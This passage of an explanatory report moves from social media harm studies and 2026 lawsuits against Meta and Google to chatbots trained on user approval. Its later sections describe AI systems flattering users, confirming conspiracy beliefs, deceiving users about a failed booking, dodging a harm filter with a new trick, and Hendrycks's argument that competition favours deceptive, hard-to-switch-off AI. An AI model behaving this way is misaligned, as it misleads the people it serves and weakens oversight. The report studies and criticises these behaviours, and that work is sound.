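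*Do social media experiments prove a link with mental health* (Ferguson, 2024) reviewed 27 experiments and found an average effect of 0.088 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch replied that the review mixed longer experiments with very short ones, in which people may mostly be feeling the discomfort of going without social media. Their objection is reasonable, but dividing the experiments after seeing the results makes it easier to find a pattern.

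Some of the best evidence of harm comes from Facebook's early days. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times from 2004. Its arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, apparently because students compared themselves unfavourably with others. But Facebook then had no autoplay, endless scrolling or ranked feed. If that effect is real, features that companies later selected by A/B test can't have caused it, though they may have added to it since.

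In a 2023 report, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that research had not shown that social media causes population-level changes in adolescents' health. The average effect is probably small, but the evidence does not rule out larger effects on some teenagers. No experiment has followed children who start using social media at six or nine and continue for a decade, the pattern of use that the first jury to hear a case about such effects had to consider.

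### The K.G.M. verdict

K.G.M., a young woman her lawyers call Kaley, began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. She sued in California, and her case became the first bellwether, a test of how juries respond to claims that thousands of others have made. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, as defendants.

The plaintiff's lawyers pointed to endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. According to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*, the jurors had to ignore the posts and videos she saw, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects companies from liability for what their users post. She had to show that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, but not that it was the only or main cause.

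On 25 March 2026, after nine days of deliberation, the jury found that both companies had been negligent in designing and running their platforms and had failed to warn users of risks they knew about. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jury awarded $3 million each in compensatory and punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. Meta's share is $4.2 million and Google's is $1.8 million. The jurors were not unanimous, and at one point they told the judge they were struggling to agree about one of the defendants.

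The companies' main defence was that Kaley's troubles had other causes. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. The defence also blamed alleged verbal and physical abuse by her parents and questioned whether "social media addiction" is a scientifically valid idea, according to FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial*. After the verdict, Meta repeated that teen mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app".

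YouTube argued that it resembles television more than social media, and produced data showing that Kaley had watched YouTube Shorts, its endlessly scrolling short videos, for an average of one minute a day since the feature began. That is a strong point against the claim that Shorts hooked her. The data matter less for claims about her childhood, because Shorts launched in 2020, when she was about 14.

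Meta and Google said they would appeal. In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports.

### What the documents show about intent

The plaintiffs' lawyers say that the companies set out to addict children. Their documents support some parts of this claim better than others.

The companies almost certainly wanted people to spend more time on their apps. Reuters reported that Kaley's lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed jurors emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Mark Zuckerberg aimed to raise time spent by double-digit percentages. Zuckerberg testified that Meta used to set such goals but had since changed its approach. However, wanting longer sessions doesn't by itself show that the companies wanted compulsive use.

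There is also evidence that employees knew some of this use was compulsive. The Associated Press reported that Lanier, in his opening statement, showed jurors a message in which a Meta employee likened Instagram to a drug and called the staff "basically pushers", as well as Google documents that compared some of the company's products to a casino. However, a remark in a chat isn't a finding, and lawyers picked these examples from a very large number of documents.

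A better example comes from the federal lawsuits. In November 2025, Reuters reported on a plaintiffs' filing about Project Mercury, a 2020 Meta study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then ended the research, saying the method was flawed. Its doubts have some basis, since participants may have felt better because they expected to, but Meta also took part in a larger deactivation experiment in 2020 that had the same weakness.

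Companies designed these features and intended people to spend the extra time. The evidence made public so far suggests that they knew about the compulsive use and let it continue, more than that they intended it. This evidence is weaker than the evidence about Facebook's ranking memos, in which managers turned down a specific, tested remedy.

The verdict doesn't settle whether the companies intended their apps to be addictive either. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes the jury as concluding that they deliberately built them that way, but negligence means carelessness and doesn't require intent. For the punitive damages, the jury also found "malice, oppression or fraud". Malice in California law includes knowingly disregarding other people's safety, so a company that learned of a danger and carried on could meet the definition without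 intending to make its app addictive.

### New Mexico

New Mexico's case against Meta had two phases, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). In the first, a jury considered whether Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act. On 24 March, the day before the Los Angeles verdict, the jury ordered the company to pay $375 million. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice, the jury found 75,000 violations and applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 to each. The total is therefore not a measurement of harm.

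In the second phase, which had no jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled in August that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal category that covers such things as pollution. He compared Meta to a factory whose fumes spread beyond its walls, and ordered it to pay another $567 million, of which $420 million is for treatment. The case also concerned sexual predators who use the platforms to reach children, so neither sum is for compulsive use alone.

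The judge wrote that Meta's platforms are a nuisance because "their purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", even where this harms teenagers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026). On this reading, Meta accepted harm in pursuing engagement, which is close to what the documents support about its intent.

Biedscheid called the platforms "a significant contributing cause" of a teen mental health crisis in New Mexico, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico court orders Meta to establish $567 million fund*. Other causes did not excuse Meta. IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* explains that he applied the old rule that a defendant must take victims as it finds them. Even if the state's teenagers were already more vulnerable than others, Meta had to repair the harm it added. The rule is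 a sensible way to assign responsibility, but it doesn't establish how much harm Meta added.

The order covers less of the product than the finding does. Biedscheid ordered Meta to stop push notifications to minors at certain hours, show them a weekly banner with sources of help, and prevent its chatbots from having romantic or sexualised exchanges with them. He did not order changes to the algorithm, endless scrolling or autoplay. Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds 'historic' victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that he repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment as the reasons. Endless scrolling and autoplay were grounds for damages in the Los Angeles case. Meta said it disagreed with the Santa Fe ruling and would appeal.

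### The August appeal and the trial that ended early

Four days after that ruling, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed an attempt by Meta and TikTok to stop similar claims before trial (*People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, 2026). The companies had argued that Section 230 protects them from being sued at all. The judges held that it is only a defence against liability, so a company that loses at trial can raise it on appeal. They did not decide whether the defence would succeed. The trial judge had already ruled that Section 230 blocks some of the claims about particular features, and those rulings stand for now.

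More than 3,000 federal lawsuits could therefore go ahead, and about 3,300 more were pending in a combined proceeding in California's state courts, according to The Korea Times' *US court rules Meta, tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits* (2026). If every California plaintiff won as much as Kaley did, the total would be almost $20 billion. Critics of the appeals ruling worry more about small websites than about Meta. A site that hosts other people's speech may now have to pay for a long defence even when it would win, and could find it cheaper to remove anything that might provoke a lawsuit.

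The trial of a lawsuit brought by 29 states against Meta opened in Oakland that month. California's lawyer told the jury that Meta's business was to "hook" users, "hold" them, "harvest" their data and "hide" the harm. Before the jury decided whether this was true, Meta agreed on 26 August to pay about $17 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The judge approved the deal the same day (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

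The sum equals about 8% of Meta's revenue for 2025, and the company has ten years to pay it. Mint's *Meta to tighten teen safety rules, age checks after $17 billion settlement* reports that the states get about $5.3 billion of the money only if TikTok and YouTube adopt comparable safeguards and together pay the same amount. Reuters' later account adds Snap to that list and puts the total at up to $18 billion. Requiring safeguards at other companies gives Meta some protection against losing teenagers to rivals with fewer limits.

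The settlement covers several features that the New Mexico order did not. According to DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement*, teenagers in the participating states will have a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, which only a parent can lift. They will have no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and a prompt will interrupt them after every 15 minutes of continuous scrolling. They will also be able to turn off autoplay and choose a feed without personalised ranking. Meta still denies wrongdoing, and the deal sets no legal precedent.

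The second Los Angeles trial also ended without a verdict. Its two plaintiffs had already settled with Meta, TikTok and YouTube, and Snap settled during the trial's opening stage (Novak Jones, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2 November 2026). Snap had argued that its app is different because it "opens to a camera, not a feed" (quoted in Legal Reader, *Meta Settles Social Media Addiction Suit Ahead of Bellwether Trial*). Another teenager had dropped his case against Meta in July, after the other three companies settled with him (Constantin, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*, 2026). The next bellwether trials are due in March 2027.

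### What a verdict establishes

Jurors and researchers answer different questions, and the legal ones are often narrower than the headlines.

| Decision | What the court had to find | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| K.G.M., negligence | Careless design was a substantial factor in one woman's harm | How much of the harm it caused, and whether most children suffer any |
| K.G.M., punitive damages | Malice, oppression or fraud | Whether the companies wanted users to become addicted |
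| New Mexico jury | Meta broke a consumer protection law 75,000 times | The size of any effect on mental health |
| New Mexico judge | The platforms contribute significantly to a crisis | How large the crisis would be without them |
| Ninth Circuit | Section 230 doesn't prevent a lawsuit | Whether the products harm anyone |

The K.G.M. jury had to judge what one person's life would have been like with differently designed apps, which no experiment can show. An average effect of 0.06 standard deviations is compatible with severe harm to a few people and none to everyone else, so the verdict and the small averages don't contradict each other. One case can't show how common such harm is, and the cases that reach a verdict aren't a fair sample, since companies can settle those they fear losing and plaintiffs can drop weak ones.

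In this litigation, the jurors had to separate the design of the apps from the content on them, because Section 230 requires it. The research on mental health doesn't separate the two. Someone who deactivates Instagram gives up endless scrolling, but also the pictures, the comments and contact with her friends there. The deactivation experiments can therefore neither confirm nor contradict the jury's finding that design did the harm.

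The companies could test this directly by removing autoplay or endless scrolling for a random group of teenagers and surveying them for a year. The settlement may let outside researchers run a similar test. Its limits end at 18, so they could compare people just under 18 with people just over it, before and after the limits take effect. The comparison would be imperfect because turning 18 changes other things and some teenagers lie about their age, but it would measure the effect of changing the design while most of the content and the friends stayed the same.

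## What happens when chatbots are trained on user approval

A feed chooses among posts that people have already written, while a chatbot writes each reply for one reader, who may then rate it. If training rewards replies that please the reader, the chatbot can learn new ways to please, much as creators learned to write for the feed. The best-known result is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

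### How ratings enter training and release

A chatbot starts as a language model, which learns to continue text by training on a very large collection of writing. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, and after that they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies, other programs score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. One common scoring program is a preference model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of replies to predict which one a person would prefer. Developers now also use training material generated from written principles, but human feedback still plays a central part, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude.

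Paid raters used to supply most of this feedback, but users can supply it for free by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that this changes what a model can learn. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves in a conversation before rating it, so the model can also learn tricks that work on particular kinds of users.

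Users' reactions also affect which versions a company releases. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tries a new version on a small number of users and compares thumbs ratings, preferences between side-by-side replies, and usage patterns. Approval can therefore select for behaviour twice, once in training and again at release, just as engagement selects twice in a feed.

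In training, approval is usually one score among several. Suppose someone asks whether she should put her savings into a friend's restaurant. A candid reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for predicted approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight $w$ and quality has weight $1-w$, the candid reply leads by

$$0.2(1-w) - 0.4w = 0.2 - 0.6w$$

Training favours the candid reply when $w$ is below one third and the flattering reply when $w$ is above it, although nobody wrote a rule favouring flattery.

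*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which argues for a different training objective, distinguishes answers that a user can judge at once from those she can't. Someone who asks for working code soon finds out whether it runs, but someone who asks whether to leave her husband may not know for years if the advice was good. She can still rate it today, so training relies on that immediate rating, much as feeds rely on clicks.

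### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users, and OpenAI later wrote that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also found that memory made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

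Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of questions, and the users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had not added a test for it to the release process, so it had to weigh the favourable results against a few testers' unease. It launched the update because of the users' response, a decision it described a week later as "the wrong call".

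By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The fuller one, dated 2 May, named users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a factor and disclosed the testers' doubts.

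This is a strong case of undesigned behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but sycophancy rose with the update and fell when the company withdrew it. There is no sign that OpenAI recognised the problem before launch and left it in for the sake of its metrics.

The episode is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were to blame, because OpenAI introduced several changes together and reversed them together. OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Neither account gives the weight of the ratings, the size of the A/B test or any measure of how much more sycophantic the model became.

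The shorter account also included a promise to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That would help if people tire of flattery. But in the recommender simulations, training for long-term engagement rewarded a program for changing its users' tastes, so training for the longer term is not automatically safer.

### Why flattery passes a user test

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied how common flattery is and how people respond to it. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the poster in every case, but eleven widely used models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. The researchers also collected 6,560 statements about deceit, self-harm, irresponsibility and other problematic conduct. Among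 the models' replies that clearly approved or disapproved, 47% approved.

The Reddit figure may overstate sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts where the verdict went against the poster, so the human rate of agreement with the poster is zero by construction, and a model that sincerely disagreed with the voters would count as sycophantic. But it's hard to explain half of the cases by sincere disagreement.

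In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some talked to a sycophantic version, which endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and others to a version that didn't. The people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

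The other experiment, in which 804 people read a written dispute and one reply, found larger effects on judgement. Participants who read the sycophantic reply rated the person in the story two points more in the right and were 1.45 points less willing to make amends on that person's behalf. They again rated the reply's quality 9% higher.

An A/B test that recorded ratings and return visits would probably have picked the sycophantic version, without showing that its users had become less willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues measured whether people intended to return, not whether they did.

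This unwillingness may be partly because the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view. But the experiments compared affirming advice with non-affirming advice, so part of the gap may exist because the non-affirming advice made people more contrite. In the live study, nobody knew who had been at fault, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

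### How Claude's users rated risky conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for more serious effects in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had language models classify the conversations and summarise common patterns. They use "disempowerment potential" to mean the risk that Claude might distort someone's view of reality, make moral judgements in their place, or take over decisions that depend on their values.

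Severe potential for distorting reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and severe forms of the other two were rarer. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 a day. The risk also depends heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

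When Claude risked distorting someone's view of reality, it did so most often through sycophantic validation and rarely through outright invention. In some conversations it confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. These users typically returned with more elaborate claims, which Claude also confirmed.

To see how people rated such exchanges, Sharma and colleagues classified another 500,000 conversations that had received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three risks, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation.

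Among conversations that showed signs of actual harm, ratings were again above average where users appeared to have adopted a false belief. They were well below average where users had acted on advice or accepted a moral judgement against their own values, often with signs of regret. Thumbs ratings can therefore discourage harms that users notice, but they may reward harms that go unnoticed, since someone whom Claude has convinced of a conspiracy theory has no reason to give it a low rating.

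These are correlations. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and there was no comparison with how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. Users may also have liked the warmth of a conversation rather than the risky part of it, although the pattern held within every subject area. The classifier, a Claude model, came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

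The share of rated conversations with at least moderate potential rose over the year, particularly from about June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise was gradual, more of the conversations concerned personal matters, and the people who left ratings may have changed, so this doesn't show that training made Claude worse. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any single cause.

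Researchers also tested a preference model, of the kind that would score replies in Anthropic-style training, on 360 invented conversations that invited a risky reply. The model had been explicitly trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes preferred the reply with more potential to disempower the user. Replacing users' ratings with a preference model may therefore reduce the problem without removing it.

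### Chatbots that learned whom to mislead

Outsiders can't watch a commercial model learn from its users' ratings, so Williams and colleagues simulated the process in 2024. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model already trained for safety. It talked to simulated users, whose reactions counted as thumbs up or down, and training made well-rated replies more likely. The researchers repeated this cycle several times in four kinds of conversation.

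| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a risky action | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | Leave out the drawbacks |
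| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. The researchers had built simulated users who rewarded it, but the model behaved well at first in nearly all of these conversations, and the harmful replies arose only from random variation in its answers.

Most real people wouldn't approve of a therapist encouraging a drug habit, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy conversations with a mixture of users, only some of whom rated harmful encouragement highly. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to identify them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

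To see why this can happen, suppose susceptible users give a thumbs-up to 90% of encouraging replies and 30% of cautious ones, while everyone else approves of 20% and 70%, respectively.

| What the chatbot does | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Cautions everyone | 69.2% |
| Encourages everyone | 21.4% |
| Encourages only the susceptible 2% | 70.4% |

In an A/B test, the last chatbot would score 1.2 points higher than the first. A reviewer who read 50 of its conversations chosen at random would have a 36% chance of seeing no harmful reply.

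The simulated chatbot's harmful behaviour was also hard to detect. When 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Those tests use their own prompts, which don't contain the cues that trigger the harmful replies.

The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in conventional safety data improved the model's test scores but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when that data made up three quarters of the training material. Using another language model to discard harmful conversations before training worked better, though not reliably. In the booking conversations, this filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but training then rewarded a different trick, asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

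Whether to call this manipulation depends on the definition. Carroll and colleagues (2023) consider four possible elements: an incentive to influence someone, intent, covertness and harm. The simulated chatbot had an incentive, since the ratings rewarded influence, and its advice was harmful. Some of its influence was also covert, because users couldn't see that a booking had failed.

Intent is harder to establish. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. Williams and colleagues had their chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. This reasoning usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often it included a willingness to deceive. However, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply.

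Similar behaviour appeared in another family of models, with up to 27 billion parameters. But the experiments did not involve real users, and commercial developers combine user approval with other signals. The experiments also did not show that longer conversations lead to more harmful behaviour, because training on conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to increase it much beyond what one or two steps produced.

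### Moloch's Bargain and its 188.6%

A company might train a model to win over an audience instead of the person it is talking to. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether this makes models less truthful. Two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. They had instructions to stay faithful to a product description, a candidate's biography or a news article.

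Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 characters from a dialogue dataset, who chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou then trained the writers in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model trains on the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages. Those comments can include details that votes don't record, such as which claim won someone over.

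After training, GPT-4o checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles in each task. The table gives the percentage it flagged.

| Behaviour | Qwen: before | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback | Llama: before | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populism in campaigns | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
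| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Unsafe encouragement in posts | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

The paper's most striking claim is that a 7.5% boost in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Both figures are for Qwen trained with text feedback. Its posts beat the untrained model's in 57.5% of contests, instead of half. The 188.6% increase in disinformation was a rise of only 3.1 percentage points, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49.

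With the same training, Llama's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though its posts also became more popular. The average rate for the two models rose from 4.7% to 5.2%, a relative increase of 9%. Qwen's increase is too large to be due to chance, but expressing it as a percentage of a very low starting rate makes it look like a general rule, which Llama's result contradicts.

The paper's average has the same weakness. El and Zou report a rise of 71% by averaging the percentage changes over both models and both training methods, but averaging the underlying rates gives a rise of 11%. Some of the other headline figures are presented together but come from different experiments. The 4.9% gain in vote share matches Llama with text feedback, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation beside it matches Qwen with rejection fine-tuning.

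The check for disinformation is crude as well, because it flags any number or quantitative claim that isn't in the source article. It catches a post that raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80, but it would also flag a correct figure that the article left out.

El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. Populism and misrepresentation in sales rose again on average, but disinformation in campaigns did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Disinformation in posts rose from 2.70% to 4.79% for Qwen with text feedback and fell in the other three cases.

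The untrained Qwen model had a disinformation rate of 1.66% in one set of experiments and 2.70% in the other, even though the audience plays no part in what an untrained model writes. Differences of about a percentage point can therefore arise by chance, and the changes in sales misrepresentation for both models in the table are smaller than that. The rise in populism is the most consistent result, since it appears for both models, both methods and both audiences. But the check for it looks for phrases such as "fight for the people", which human candidates also use to win votes.

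In the only test that involved real people, 38 participants made 925 comparisons of sales pitches and preferred the trained Llama model's pitch 56.2% of the time, close to the simulated figure. Training on a simulated audience can evidently make a pitch more persuasive to human readers. The test didn't measure whether participants would still prefer the pitch after learning that a claim in it was false. El and Zou point out that real users know things about the world and can punish fabrication.

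### Companion chatbots

Some companies train on engagement more directly. Companion chatbots act as a friend or romantic partner, so their makers are selling conversation. Chai Research, which runs a companion app, published its method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine and colleagues, 2023). The company trained a scoring model on signs of engagement in users' past conversations. The chatbot then drafted several replies, and the scoring model rejected those it rated poorly. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, the method lengthened the average conversation by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%.

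This method works like a ranked feed, except that it ranks draft replies instead of posts. It requires no change to the language model, so a company can apply it to any model. Longer conversations and better retention show that the method kept people talking, but not whether those people were less lonely or more dependent.

People also treat general-purpose chatbots as companions. Sharma and colleagues analysed 4,150 Claude conversations with moderate or severe signs of emotional attachment. Users most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist, and many as a romantic partner. Some kept files of shared memories and anniversary dates, and worried that message limits would cut them off. Conversations with stronger attachment were also more likely to contain evidence that a risk had turned into actual harm.

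Anthropic's data can't show that training caused the attachment, since isolated people may seek out a chatbot and grow attached to whatever they find. Testing whether training causes attachment to companion apps would take an experiment that randomly assigned people to engagement-trained or ordinary versions and followed them for months, as researchers have done with feeds. Attachment does make a change of model hard on users, some of whom mourned GPT-4o when OpenAI withdrew it in August 2025. Some US states have meanwhile begun to regulate companion apps.

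### Measuring and countering sycophancy

After the April 2025 update, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to stop a launch, even when the A/B tests look good. It said it would announce even subtle updates, let some volunteers test new versions early, and give more weight to feedback from people who try a model by hand. It also planned to change its training and system prompts to steer models away from flattery.

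OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, describes how the company trained the model to be less sycophantic. OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy on conversations that resembled real use, and used the score as a reward signal in training. In early measurements on live traffic, it found 69% less sycophancy in replies to free users and 75% less in replies to paying users than with the latest version of GPT-4o.

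That is a large reduction, but OpenAI chose the measure and ran the evaluation itself. A sycophancy score also becomes another proxy once it is used as a training target. A model could learn to avoid the phrases that the scorer labels as flattery and still tell people what they want to hear, just as the booking chatbot got around its filter.

Earlier tests of sycophancy mostly checked whether a model would agree with a stated claim, such as a wrong answer about geography. Cheng and colleagues' test instead counts how often a model endorses what the user did. The choice of test matters because a model can contradict a user and still be sycophantic. For example, if someone writes that she thinks she did something wrong, a model can disagree by assuring her that she did what was right for her.

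To catch a chatbot that misleads only some users, a developer has to examine its replies to the kinds of users it encountered in training. Williams and colleagues note that only the developer can do this, because nobody else has access to those conversations. Sharma and colleagues published their classification prompts so other companies could run the same analysis on their own chatbots, which would at least allow comparisons.

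Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer a mode that optimises for long-term well-being, using signals such as whether people later regretted a decision or made progress towards a goal. Users could ask the chatbot to be a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them, and they could always overrule its objections. Making the mode optional avoids challenging people who don't want it, but it may miss those who most need it, such as someone who wants an ally in a feud and is unlikely to choose the coach. The proposal has not been tested, and collecting reliable reports of regret months later would be slow and expensive.

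### From simulation to deployed chatbots

Nobody has publicly shown that a deployed chatbot learned from ratings to identify susceptible users, as the chatbot in the simulation did. Even for ordinary sycophancy, it is unclear how much user feedback contributes. Williams and colleagues point out that models may pick up some of it from the human writing they are first trained on, in which people often flatter each other.

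A company could measure how much user ratings contribute by training two versions of a model that differ only in whether ratings count, and giving each to randomly chosen users. It would need to compare the replies as well as the approval scores, and to look separately at people who seem vulnerable, because an average over everyone would hide harm to 2% of users. OpenAI says it often tests adjustments separately before combining them into an update. It may therefore already know how GPT-4o behaved when the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal was the only change, though in its two accounts it says only that each change had looked beneficial.

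## Selection between competing models and companies

After a chatbot wins an A/B test, its maker can still replace it, its users can leave for a rival, and investors can stop funding the company. These choices shape later chatbots, because developers build on the models they keep and copy the rivals that do well.

### Hendrycks's argument, premise by premise

Hendrycks argues that this competition will favour AI systems that behave selfishly. He starts from Lewontin's conditions for selection, and his argument that AI will meet them is fairly uncontroversial. Systems will vary, because an army, a company and a person who wants an assistant need different ones. Successors will inherit features, because developers modify old versions or, when they train a model from scratch, reuse the designs and data that worked before. And people will buy, copy and imitate some systems more than others.

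Hendrycks's next premise is that some traits that help a system spread are bad for people. A system can spread by being useful, but also by only appearing useful. Operators are less likely to switch off a system they rely on for their work or well-being, so such systems should become more common. An agent told only not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one that must never break it, and will sometimes do better. Hendrycks calls such behaviour selfish, meaning that it helps a system spread, often at others' expense. A system can behave this way without intentions, as a liver fluke does when it makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it.

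Finally, Hendrycks argues that competition will weaken people's efforts to remove these traits. Some developers may build unselfish systems, but less careful rivals will outcompete them. As evidence, he cites the history of AI. People could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, but developers then moved to neural networks, which perform better and are much harder to inspect. If all the premises hold, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, although he accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent this.

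The history shows developers giving up transparency for performance, but it doesn't show self-preservation or deception spreading because they helped a system compete, so it supports less than Hendrycks needs. The first part of his argument also applies to web browsers, one of his examples, because they vary, inherit features and compete. Internet Explorer lost to Chrome largely because it worked badly, which suggests that whether selection produces anything harmful depends on what it rewards.

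### Selection pressures among AI agents

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) compare training to the growth of a single organism. They compare the forces that determine whether an organism survives and reproduces to the decisions of developers, consumers and regulators about which models to use, copy or ban. They also distinguish selection from competition, because agents can compete without adapting.

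One of their warnings is about developers who select agents by performance relative to rivals. Suppose one agent earns 3 while its rival earns 4, and another earns 2 while its rival earns nothing. The first earns more, but it finishes 1 behind its rival, while the second finishes 2 ahead. A developer who selects by the size of the lead will therefore keep the second agent, which holds its rival back. Market share is also a relative measure, so the same problem can arise between companies.

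A 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, described by Hammond and colleagues, suggests that competition doesn't always lead to the same traits. Agents repeatedly played a game that tests cooperation, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Agents built on Claude cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time throughout. Those built on GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, and those built on Gemini were often below 60%. All three groups faced the same kind of selection, so the outcome depended heavily on the starting model. However, the game was simple and the models are now old.

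### Dogs, airlines and chatbots

Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but reject Hendrycks's conclusion. They argue that he uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, but people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds became meek and obedient.

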